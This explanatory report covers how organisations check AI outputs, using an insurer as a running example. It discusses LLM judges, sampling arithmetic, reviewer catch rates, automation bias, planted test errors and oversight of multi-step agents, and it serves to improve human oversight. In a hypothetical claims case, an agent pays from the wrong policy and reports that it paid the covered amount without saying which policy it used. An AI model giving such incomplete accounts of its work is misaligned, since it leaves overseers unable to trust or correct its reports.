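Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a judge. The insurer needs to know what share of the bad answers the judge flags and what share of the good ones it flags by mistake. In an example from language testing, *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used a panel of models to look for faulty items in a set of sentence pairs. By human judgement, 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, but the panel flagged only 1.7%, so it missed more than two thirds of the faults even if every flag was correct. The best of the seven automated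 checkers did about as well as one human judge, but not as well as three.

Judges do better on some tasks. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compares a judge built on GPT-4o with ordinary human annotators on 522 customer-support cases, using an expert's labels as the standard. The judge beat the annotators on almost every measure and worked about 15 times faster. It checked whether each summary covered the customer's issue, recorded the agent's promises, and was true to the conversation. The judge was given all the information it needed for these checks, which isn't the case when it has to check whether an answer matches the insurer's current terms.

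The only way to find out is to test the judge on answers that people have also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses such a set to estimate both of the judge's error rates and then correct its results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluations instead treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply only rough corrections.

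Labellers should not see the judge's verdict first, or they may simply agree with it. In a study of Alibaba's customer service, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), two trained assistants labelled 500 chats without seeing the model's labels. Agreement was high, but some disagreements came from incomplete chat logs, such as those missing a customer's screenshot. The insurer would have the same problem if its log left out the booklet.

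Labelling a random 500 answers may also give the insurer only a rough estimate of the judge's detection rate, because the sample would contain only about ten serious errors. If the judge flagged seven of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If it flagged 140 of 200 known errors, the range would narrow to roughly 63% to 76%. The insurer can collect known errors from earlier reviews and complaints, but a judge may be worse at detecting the errors that people miss, which this collection would leave out.

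For this reason a judge may not save any human work if the insurer only wants to know its error rate. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of one model judging another on text questions. Calibrating the judge took fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers directly in only six of those pairings, and in none of the pairings tested on questions with images. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers and simulated the audits, so the figures won't carry over exactly. But the finding suggests using a judge mainly to find bad answers before they go out, and a random sample checked by people to measure how many there are.

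A judge can also match people's opinions and still measure the wrong thing. T-Tech calibrated a judge against human labels and used it to compare its assistant's answers with templates of good replies from human staff. The judge rated one version of the assistant better in 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. In a live trial, that version closed 79% of conversations without human help, against 84% for the other version. Experts found critical errors in 2.8% of its reviewed conversations, against 0.9% for the other version.

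### The insurer's month

Suppose the insurer screens its answers with rules and a tested judge. The screen flags 1,000 of the month's 10,000 answers, and these contain 140 of the 200 serious errors. The software holds the flagged answers until a reviewer has read them. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the answers they read.

| | Answers | Serious errors | Stopped | Sent to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
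| Flagged and reviewed | 1,000 | 140 | 112 | 28 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 112 | 88 |

The screen and the reviewers together cut the number of serious errors that reach customers by more than half. However, the screen flags 860 good answers and lets 60 bad ones through, so its overall accuracy is 90.8%, lower than that of the judge that approves everything. The 860 customers with good answers also have to wait for a reviewer, which is a real drawback in a service that people use because it is quick.

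To the reviewers, the month looks like a success because they stopped 112 errors and have no record of the 60 the screen missed. To look for missed errors, the insurer has reviewers read a random sample of 450 of the 9,000 unflagged answers. The sample should contain about three errors. These answers have already gone out, so the review protects few people directly, though the insurer can write to the customers affected. Its main purpose is to help the insurer learn that the screen misses errors, and what kind.

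Three errors in 450 answers would mean about 60 in 9,000, but with so few errors in the sample, the true number could be anywhere from about a dozen to 170. If reviewers find nine errors in 1,350 answers over three months, the range narrows to between about 27 and 114 a month, provided nothing important changed during that time. Because reviewers overlook some errors, there is nearly a one in ten chance that they find none in a month's sample, so a month with no errors found is not good evidence that the answers have improved.

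How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. T-Tech had decided in advance that critical errors must stay below 5%. Its experts reviewed 722 conversation segments and put the rate at 0.7%, with a range of 0.3% to 1.6%. The whole range is below 5%, so the estimate is precise enough to show that the assistant met the limit, even though the true rate could be three critical errors per thousand segments or sixteen.

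Reviewing 1,000 flagged and 450 sampled answers takes 72.5 hours, just under half of one person's working month. If the insurer dropped the screen and reviewed a random sample of 1,450 answers instead, reviewers would see about 29 serious errors and catch 23. If it spent the time only on flagged answers, it might stop a few more errors but would not know what the screen missed. Keeping about a third of the hours for the random sample seems a reasonable compromise, and the insurer could change the split once it has a better idea of how well the screen works.

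### How many reviews does it take to find a rare failure?

Suppose the old booklet leads to ten wrong answers a month about empty homes, or one in 1,000. How likely is a reviewer to come across at least one of them? If a failure occurs in a share p of all answers and somebody reviews n answers picked at random, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The part in brackets is the chance that a single answer is free of the failure. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n answers are free of it, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of finding at least one failure. If p is 0.001, 300 reviews give a chance of about 26%. The insurer needs about 2,995 reviews, or 150 hours of reading, for a 95% chance.

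The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only 60%, the insurer has to multiply p by 0.6, and the number of reviews needed rises to about 4,990. The formula also assumes that reviewers pick answers at random and that failures are independent. Someone who reads 300 answers from one Monday learns less than the formula implies, because a fault may affect only certain days or topics.

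At 450 reviews a month, the insurer could easily take half a year to notice the booklet, and by then about sixty customers would have had the wrong answer. Reviewing answers where errors are likely is much quicker. If customers ask forty questions a month about empty homes and ten of the answers are wrong, p is 25% within that group, and eleven reviews give a 96% chance of finding an error. The insurer knew it had changed this limit, so it had a good reason to check those answers.

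*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to audits of whether research staff still understand work that AI has done for them. If a quarter of the work would fail such an audit, 17 random audits are enough for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. When failures are rarer, the paper recommends also using signs of risk to choose what to audit, while keeping some audits random so that trends remain visible.

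If a sample contains no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit for the true error rate. After n reviews without an error, one can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, because at a rate of 3/n a sample of that size would be free of errors only about one time in twenty. Finding no errors in 300 answers is therefore still compatible with an error rate of up to 1%, which at the insurer means 100 serious errors a month. If reviewers recognise only 60% of errors, the limit rises to 5/n, or about 167 errors a month.

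### Testing a system together with its reviewers

The insurer's result depends on the assistant, the screen and the reviewers, so a test of the assistant alone can't predict it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to evaluate all of them together. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, and its authors mostly work at Scale AI, an AI data company. Their basic formula adds up two groups of cases:

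reliability = (share accepted × success rate of accepted cases) + (share reviewed × success rate of review)

At the insurer, 8,940 of the 9,000 unflagged answers are sound. If reviewers correct the errors they catch and do not spoil any good answers, 972 of the 1,000 reviewed answers are also sound. That makes 99.1% of all answers sound, compared with 98% for the assistant alone.

The researchers tested the method with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the record, gave one of four verdicts ("yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "cannot tell") and stated its confidence. A clinician would review verdicts below a certain confidence level, and the rest would stand without review.

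The team used half of the cases to choose a cut-off for each system. They aimed to meet a reliability target of 76%, plus a safety margin of five points, with as little review as possible. They then tested the same cut-off on the other half. A system passed only if these new cases supported the target with 95% confidence.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5% of cases, but GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. This was mainly because Sonnet 5's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones more clearly. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence ranked the verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, so there was no usable cut-off and a person had to review every case.

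GLM-5.2 seemed to need the least supervision, with 10.9% of cases under review and an estimated reliability of 76.2%. It failed the second half of the test because the evidence supported a reliability of only 72.5% with the required confidence. Across a range of targets, 95% of the cut-offs passed when the team included the safety margin, but only 46% passed without it. An insurer that sets its screen on last month's answers and never tests it on new ones will probably overestimate how well the screen works in the same way.

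The main weakness is that no clinician reviewed anything. Chatrath and colleagues state that they assumed review resolves 90% of the cases it receives. They also calculate how much worse review could be before each system fails. Sonnet 5 would still pass if reviewers got 68% of their cases right, while GPT-5.6 Luna would need 89%. An organisation can check these figures against its own staff's performance. But the real rate could vary with the cut-off, since the cases that reach reviewers may be the hardest. The target is also low, because a system that meets it may still get almost a quarter of cases wrong. For now, READY provides better evidence that systems need different amounts of review than of how reliable any of them would be in a hospital.

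### From a flag to a duty

A flag only helps if somebody has to act on it. The design by Jerry and colleagues for medication instructions, which the researchers have not yet tested with users, has six layers:

- user needs and accessibility standards, written as requirements
- a model that drafts the instructions within fixed templates
- automatic measures of readability, faithfulness to the source and factual consistency
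- an escalation policy, which decides what a person must review
- review by medical experts, accessibility specialists and end users
- updates to the rules, prompts and thresholds, based on what reviewers found.

In the fourth and most important layer, if a draft gives a different dose from the patient's medication data, leaves out a known warning or scores too low on readability, the system can't release it until a person has reviewed it. The policy also records which signal caused the review, which passage it concerned and what kind of reviewer must resolve it, such as a doctor for the dose or an accessibility specialist for the wording.

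Jerry and colleagues treat the automatic measures as warnings and leave the final judgement to people, because a text can score well on readability and still confuse a patient. Supervisors also watch the totals, because if reviewers keep overruling the system on the same requirement, or the number of flags climbs, the rules or the model probably need attention. At the insurer, a sudden rise in flagged answers about empty homes might have led someone to the booklet. But a supervisor who sees only flags can't notice errors that were never flagged, so the insurer would have to add the random sample itself. The researchers also say they still have to test how well the automatic measures agree with human judgement.

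Much simpler arrangements are already in use. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a two-page form for state agencies, requires them to describe, for each use of AI, what people must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. For low-risk internal work, reviewers check facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts and policy references. For repetitive work, such as turning scanned pages into text, checking a sample may be enough. Riskier uses need a more detailed plan.

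The form is short enough that people may use it, and it makes one person answerable for each release. But it lets an agency decide whether it needs a log of reviews, and in many cases signing a document or closing a ticket counts as review. An agency without a log can't calculate how many errors its reviewers catch. The form also doesn't set a sample size.

It helps if reviewers agree beforehand on what counts as an error. Cousineau's *Responsible AI implementation starts with human-in-the-loop oversight* (2024) reports that hundreds of subject experts were already reviewing outputs in 2024 at Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers. In a newer account, quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Next Gen CoCounsel To Offer ‘Fiduciary-Grade’ Legal AI* (2026), the company says licensed attorneys define the correct output for each type of task before a feature goes live. The company is describing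 its own product, but the practice is sensible. The insurer's claims staff could similarly write down which mistakes count as serious, so that two reviewers of the same answer are more likely to agree.

Oregon's form also says that before releasing anything, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "I am responsible for this. If this is wrong, it's on me". This may well make people read more carefully, but a reviewer can say it in good faith and still have missed an error, as the insurer's reviewers could have done with all 28 of the serious errors they let through.

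## How often do reviewers catch the errors?

The figures for the insurer's month are based on the assumption that reviewers catch 80% of the errors they read. If they caught only a third, the insurer would pay for the same hours of reading but stop only 47 of the 140 serious errors among the flagged answers, instead of 112. Each month, 153 errors would reach customers instead of 88.

A group of doctors caught roughly a third of the errors when they checked text written by a language model.

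### Doctors who checked drafted messages

Many doctors now use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors could edit every draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits removed the errors.

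On average, the 20 doctors missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

This was a small simulation with only four faulty drafts, so the rate in a real clinic could be quite different. The doctors may have been less careful because no patient would have suffered from a mistake. On the other hand, a real clinic has more interruptions.

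Review can also work much better than this. *For the record*, an article on speech recognition software for medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in the notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that misheard words often look odd on the page, and the reviewer can compare the note with what the speaker said. Omissions are harder to spot because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

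The answer about the burst pipe would be hard to catch too, because its one wrong number does not look odd.

### Doctors with a failing AI

Reviewers also need to notice when a system that used to work well stops working well. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

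They then made it steadily less reliable. It was correct for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound in the headphones, giving participants another sign that something was badly wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the AI was wrong every time and there were only two possible verdicts, so participants gave the same wrong verdict as the AI in about 42% of cases.

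Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. The researchers hoped this technique, called cognitive forcing, would make people more willing to overrule the AI. It did not improve performance. In the last block, those who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's verdict first. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, this gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm.

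The group that judged first made its initial verdicts without the AI. These were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but participants became less confident in them. As the AI got worse, participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said it had.

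Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. People and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. In the first block, participants scored below the 90% they would have reached by accepting all the AI's verdicts. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI alone but worse than people without it.

The experiment has limits. Participants had no patient in front of them and no other medical information, and few real systems go from 90% to zero within forty cases. All participants saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or habit could have affected the results. The mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the result there. The experiment also did not test a slow decline over several months, which might be even harder to notice.

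### Why careful people miss errors

One explanation is automation bias, in which people use the machine's suggestion as a shortcut and stop looking for information themselves. A reviewer at the insurer reads that the damage is not covered because the flat was empty for more than thirty days. The reasoning makes sense, so she does not open the current terms.

Another explanation is anchoring, where the first answer people see pulls their later judgement towards it. Even if the reviewer opens the terms, she may look for the passage that confirms the answer instead of reading what the limit is.

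Reviewers can also anchor on their own opinion. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out that doctors often dismiss correct suggestions from an AI because they prefer their first impression, and accept wrong ones that agree with it. An experienced claims handler who remembers the old thirty-day limit would confidently approve the answer about the burst pipe.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in "Ironies of Automation", her 1983 paper on industrial plants. Engineers automate routine work because machines do it more reliably, and leave people to watch for the rare moments when the machine fails. But people are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they are less prepared to take over. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count her paper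 among decades of research on the same questions in aviation, nuclear power and other fields.

A better assistant can therefore make the reviewers worse at catching errors. If the insurer's assistant made 20 serious errors a month instead of 200, a reviewer might read for days without finding one. She would have good reason to trust the assistant, so she might well miss the next error. Customers would still be better off, because even if the reviewers missed every error, only 20 a month would reach them. But the insurer could no longer assume that the reviewers catch 80% of the errors.

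### Ability and willingness to object

A reviewer can miss an error because she does not recognise it, or because she doubts the answer but lets it pass. Signal detection theory provides a way to measure these separately, using two figures for each reviewer. The hit rate is the share of bad answers she objects to, and the false alarm rate is the share of good answers she objects to.

The theory converts both rates with a function called z, which shows where a percentage falls on a bell curve. A rate of 50% is exactly in the middle, so z is 0. For 80%, z is 0.84, and for 10% it is −1.28. Two formulas then describe the reviewer:

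d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The first, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), measures how well she can tell bad answers from good ones. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. The second, c, is higher the more reluctant she is to object. At a c of 0, she is as likely to miss an error as to raise a false alarm.

Suppose the insurer has two reviewers, Anna and Ben, and gives each of them the same 1,000 flagged answers, of which 140 are bad.

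| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.05 |
| c | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Errors stopped | 112 | 70 |
| Errors missed | 28 | 70 |
| Good answers stopped by mistake | 86 | 17 |
| Share of objections that are correct | 57% | 80% |

Anna and Ben are almost equally good at telling a bad answer from a good one, but Ben objects less readily and lets half the errors through. A manager who looks only at how often objections are right will think Ben is the better reviewer. If the manager complains to Anna about her 86 false alarms, she will probably object less readily too, and miss more errors.

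Ben needs to hear that a mistaken objection takes up a few minutes of the insurer's time, while a missed error can cost a customer thousands. A course on policy terms would not help him much. Training would make more sense for a reviewer with a low d′, who does not recognise the errors.

The theory also shows why it helps to screen answers before people read them. If Anna read all 10,000 answers at the same rates, she would catch 160 of the 200 errors but also object to 980 good answers, so about six in seven of her objections would be wrong. Most people in that position would start to assume the assistant was right when they were unsure, and their hit rate would fall.

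The formulas for these measures assume that good and bad answers form two bell curves of the same width, which is rarely exactly true. The results also vary a lot when there are only a handful of test cases, and a reviewer who catches every error has no finite d′. But even a rough estimate is more useful than a hit rate alone, because it helps distinguish between problems that need different solutions. The doctors who missed two thirds of the faulty drafts may not have seen the errors, or they may have been reluctant to change a draft that looked good enough.

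### When people and AI do better together

The results so far are discouraging, but a larger body of research has more mixed findings. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together.

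People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average, which is a fairly large effect. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. On average, an organisation that cared only about performance would therefore have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks. In one, participants identified fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, they classified pictures of birds. The AI was again right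 73% of the time, but participants reached 81% alone and 90% with its help.

A plausible explanation is that people who know a subject well also know when to ignore the machine. The insurer should therefore choose reviewers who know its policies better than the assistant does, at least on the questions they review. A temporary worker relying on the same outdated booklet as the assistant would add little.

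Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing between fixed options, and somewhat better when creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

Most of these experiments took place before language models became common at work. They also measured the quality of joint decisions, which is not quite the same as how many errors a reviewer catches.

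The results may also look so poor because participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the same experiments and found that a typical one lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 published studies had any condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case, and without that feedback it is hard to work out when to trust the AI.

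Results tended to be better where participants were told whether they had been right, but the evidence is tentative, and none of the studies compared groups with and without this feedback. As was usual, participants in the heart-sound experiment didn't get it. If they had, the doctors might have noticed sooner that the system was failing.

### Do the usual remedies work?

One remedy for careless review is to have reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. The heart-sound experiment tested this directly, and it did not help. The remedy is also slow for generated text. A reviewer at the insurer would have to answer the customer's question herself before reading the assistant's answer, and the insurer would lose most of the time it had hoped to save. It may still be worth doing in a few serious cases, or occasionally to keep reviewers in practice, a possible benefit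 that Schlicker and colleagues suggest.

#### Showing sources

Reviewers could also see the source behind each answer. None of these studies tested sources, but many tested explanations of how the AI reached its result. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. According to Berger and colleagues, this average may combine two opposite effects. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though this figure rests on only 24 of the 172 results with explanations and could be due to chance. Explanations may become useful to people only after they have found out a few times that a convincing one was wrong.

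Unlike an explanation, a source is something the reviewer can open and check. But the answer about the burst pipe came from an outdated booklet, and seeing the page with the thirty-day limit would have made the reviewer even more certain that the answer was right. The consultancy BCG recommends showing evidence against an output as well as evidence for it, which is sensible, though BCG offers no data to support it. At the insurer, the software could show the booklet's date and the matching paragraph of the current terms next to each answer.

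#### Planting errors

The insurer could also slip known errors into the queue and tell reviewers when they have missed one. BCG claims, again without data, that such reminders are often enough to keep people careful. The finding about feedback gives the idea some indirect support.

Planted errors show how many errors reviewers catch, which is useful even if they do not make anyone more careful. Neely (2026) argues in *A human in the loop is not a control* that executives who cannot show how many errors their reviewers catch should not claim to have human oversight. That is an opinion, but without this measurement an organisation has to guess, as the insurer did with its 80%.

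Suppose the insurer plants 40 wrong answers a month among the 1,000 flagged ones. Reading them takes two hours. If reviewers catch 32, the true catch rate is probably between 65% and 90%, and after a few months the insurer will know it more precisely. The insurer also needs some answers it knows are good, so it can count false alarms and calculate d′ and c.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If the insurer plants only absurd answers, reviewers will catch nearly all of them and still miss an outdated limit. It can reuse errors from past complaints with the details changed, and add a few based on recent changes in its policies. The software must also keep every planted answer from reaching a customer. In fairness, the insurer should tell reviewers in advance that the queue contains tests, but not which answers they are.

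A check that takes much less effort is to compare how often reviewers reject answers with how often they should. In BCG's example, a company expects 20% of outputs to be wrong, but its reviewers reject only 5%. Either the system has improved or people have stopped reading properly. Matching rates don't prove that reviewers are reading properly, however, because a reviewer who rejected every seventh answer without reading it would come very close to the 14% that the insurer expects.

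#### Smaller queues and rotation

Giving reviewers less to read, or moving them to other work every hour or two, should reduce tiredness and fading attention, but none of these studies tested either measure. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen list four conditions for meaningful oversight: time to assess outputs, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Time is probably the easiest to cut without anyone noticing.

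If the insurer raised the threshold for flagging so that reviewers had 500 answers to check instead of 1,000, some of the 140 errors would no longer be in the queue. Reviewers would then have to catch a larger share of the remaining errors to catch as many as before. The insurer could avoid this by keeping the queue as it is and hiring another reviewer. Rotation is cheaper, but it doesn't help an alert reviewer who doesn't know the current terms.

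#### A second reader

If each reader catches 80% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, adding a second reader would raise the share caught to 96%, and fewer than six of the 140 errors would get through.

In practice, two readers often miss the same errors. Suppose 15% of the errors involve a recent change that neither reader knows about. Each still catches 80% overall, but the two together catch just under 85%, so the second reader doubles the cost and adds less than five percentage points.

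The experiment with drafted messages allows a rough estimate of how often two reviewers would both miss an error. If 13 of 20 doctors miss the error in a draft, two doctors picked at random from the group will both miss it about 41% of the time. If 15 miss it, the worst case Epocrates reports, the figure is about 55%. A second doctor would have caught some of the errors, but many would still have reached the patient.

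False alarms increase as well. If either reader can stop an answer and each wrongly objects to 10% of the good ones, the pair may stop up to 19%, or 163 of the 860 good answers in the insurer's queue. The second reader is more useful if he brings different knowledge, as a claims specialist would when reading after a customer-service employee. He should also not see the first reader's verdict, because it would be one more influence on his judgment.

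### Is checking worth the time?

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that no remedy can give organisations both the time savings of general-purpose AI and real human checking. Their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, is about the police, but they expect the same difficulty in other public services.

Older AI tools did one narrow job, and the people using them did a different one. For example, a tool might compare two photographs and report how likely it is that they show the same person. An officer does not need to repeat the comparison. She knows how often the tool is wrong, adds what she knows about the case, and decides what to do.

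To find a mistake in a language model's summary of a case file, a police officer has to know what a correct summary would contain. Unless she already knows, in which case she did not need the summary, she has to read the file, which is the work the model was supposed to save her. Relins and Birks conclude that these tools save time only to the extent that people check less. They want police forces to stop using them in operations until there is enough evidence about how they behave in particular tasks.

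The argument is a strong one, but it depends on how long a check takes, and the paper contains no measurements of that. Suppose a summary takes 30 minutes by hand. An employee checks each AI draft and rewrites one in five from scratch. The average time is

time to check + (share redone × time by hand)

If a check takes 10 minutes, the total is 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 minutes, and the organisation saves almost half the time. If a check takes 25 minutes, the total is 31 minutes, and working without the AI would be quicker. The two methods take the same time when a check takes 24 minutes.

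Checking is often much quicker than doing the work, and when it is, people can do real checking and still save time. Writing a good answer about empty homes takes a while, but a reviewer with the current terms open at the right page can confirm the limit in less than a minute. Relins and Birks go too far when they treat recognising a correct answer as equivalent to producing one.

Reviewers can check summaries more reliably. An employee at the insurer can look up each statement in the summary of a long claims file, which may well take 10 minutes. This will catch a wrong date or an invented payment, but not the omission of a letter in which the customer said she was about to lose her home. Somebody has to read the whole file to notice that, and the check then takes 25 minutes.

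The 16-minute figure also leaves out the consequences of bad drafts that the quick check misses. If employees catch 80% of the bad drafts and therefore redo one in five of all drafts, then a quarter of all drafts are bad, and one in twenty summaries is filed with a serious fault. People who write summaries by hand also make mistakes, so the organisation would need to know their error rate too before it could say whether it had gained anything.

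Evidence from medicine suggests that AI drafting often saves less time than people expect. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In real clinics, doctors seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many doctors felt that the drafts made their work easier. That feeling has some value, but a manager who relies on it may overestimate the time saved.

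In a larger study published in July 2026, researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors, and built a tool that compares AI drafts with real replies (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). Shryock (2026), in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that the drafts often created more editing work than they saved. Comparing texts measures time only indirectly, because a doctor may be happy to send a draft that differs a lot from what she would have written.

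The insurer's assistant saves time, but partly in the way that Relins and Birks object to. Most of the savings come from the 9,000 answers a month that nobody reads before they go out, and 60 of those contain a serious error. The insurer can decide that this is acceptable for questions about opening hours but not for questions about cover. It should make that decision openly instead of telling its board that a person checks the assistant's work.

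The insurer could combine the two kinds of check on claims files by having employees spend the full 25 minutes on every tenth summary and 10 minutes on the rest. The average would be 17.5 minutes per file, including time spent redoing drafts, so the insurer would still save more than 12 minutes per file. It would also find out how often the summaries leave out something important, and could go back to writing them by hand if that happened often.

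## How do you oversee an AI agent that takes many steps?

So far, the insurer's assistant has only written answers. Suppose the company now lets it settle small claims. It becomes an AI agent, a system built on a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little human direction between steps. It can look up a policy, edit a customer's record and issue a payment.

A customer claims €1,800 for damage from a leaking washing machine. She has two policies with the insurer, one for her house and one for a flat she rents out. The leak was in the house, but the agent opens the policy for the flat. Under that policy she pays the first €500 of any claim, while under the right one she would pay only €150. The agent subtracts €500, pays her €1,300, closes the claim and writes that it has paid the amount her policy covers.

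The agent made one mistake and then did everything else correctly, so the result looks convincing. She is €350 short, and the record for the flat now shows a claim that never happened there. A reviewer who read only the final message would find nothing wrong, because the message omits which policy the agent used.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. With 50 steps that are each right 99% of the time, only about 61% of runs are error-free (0.99^50). For 95% of runs to be error-free, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

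In practice, steps are not independent. One misread policy can spoil the next ten steps, so errors may cluster in fewer runs than the formula implies, and an agent sometimes notices and corrects a mistake. The 61% is therefore not a forecast, but it shows why a vendor's demonstration of single steps is weak evidence of how well an agent handles whole claims.

Finally, the insurer cannot undo everything the agent does. It can correct a record, but it cannot unsend a letter, and it may be unable to recover money paid to the wrong person.

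### Five ways to oversee a run

An employee can approve the agent's plan before it starts. This helps when the agent has misunderstood the task, for instance if it plans to close the claim before the customer has sent her invoice. Here, though, the plan would have been correct: find the policy, check the cover, subtract the customer's share and pay. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of one action, such as a wrong policy number.

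The agent can also stop before a single action and ask for approval. A box showing only "Pay €1,300?" gives the employee almost nothing to judge. If it also shows the address on the policy beside the address on the plumber's invoice, she may spot the mistake in seconds.

Limits on spending and access work even when nobody is watching. The software could block payments above a certain sum, or access to any policy whose address differs from the one in the claim. The access limit would have prevented this error, but somebody has to think of it beforehand. Spending limits should apply per claim and per day as well as per payment, because many small payments can add up to a large loss.

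Agents work so fast that it is hard for an employee to watch a run live and stop it when needed. If the agent completes fifty steps in two minutes, she has less than three seconds for each. Stopping a run can also do damage. If she stops it after the agent has closed the claim but before it has paid, the customer gets nothing, and staff have no open claim to remind them that she is owed money. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore recommends that people be able to restore a safe state and withdraw the agent's access, as well as pause it.

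That leaves reviewing the record of the run afterwards, where the wrong policy number is one line among fifty. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors in long lists of steps and felt overwhelmed by them. Summaries are easier to read but can hide errors in what the agent did. The researchers also tried a new display, which made users more confident, especially when they were wrong.

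*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises another study, which compared ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The oversight method had more effect on how many problematic actions users faced than on how well they corrected them. If the same is true of insurance claims, the insurer should focus more on preventing bad actions than on relying on employees to fix them.

### Sorting the agent's actions

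The insurer can use different oversight methods for different actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes explicitly assigning a form of oversight to each kind of action. A log and a later check may be enough for low-risk steps, while payments, deletions and similar actions generally need a preview, a confirmation or an approval. The choice depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would cause and whether the insurer could undo it.

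| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the insurer undo it? | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a policy | Low in itself | Nothing to undo | Log, with a sample checked later |
| Add a note to a claim | Low | Yes, if the log keeps the old version | Log, with a sample checked later |
| Change a postal address | Medium | Yes, except for letters already sent | Automatic check, and the customer confirms |
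| Pay up to €500 | Medium | Sometimes | Limits per claim and per day, with a sample checked the next day |
| Pay more than €500 | High | Often not | An employee approves it |
| Change bank details | High | Not once money has gone out | An employee approves it after contacting the customer |
| Refuse a claim | High | Only if the customer objects or somebody notices | An employee decides |
| Delete a claims file | High | No | The agent has no access |

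In principle, the insurer can easily reverse a refusal, but the example of the father with the burst pipe shows that people may accept a wrong refusal and pay for the repairs themselves. The insurer should therefore ask whether anyone would notice the mistake in time to undo it.

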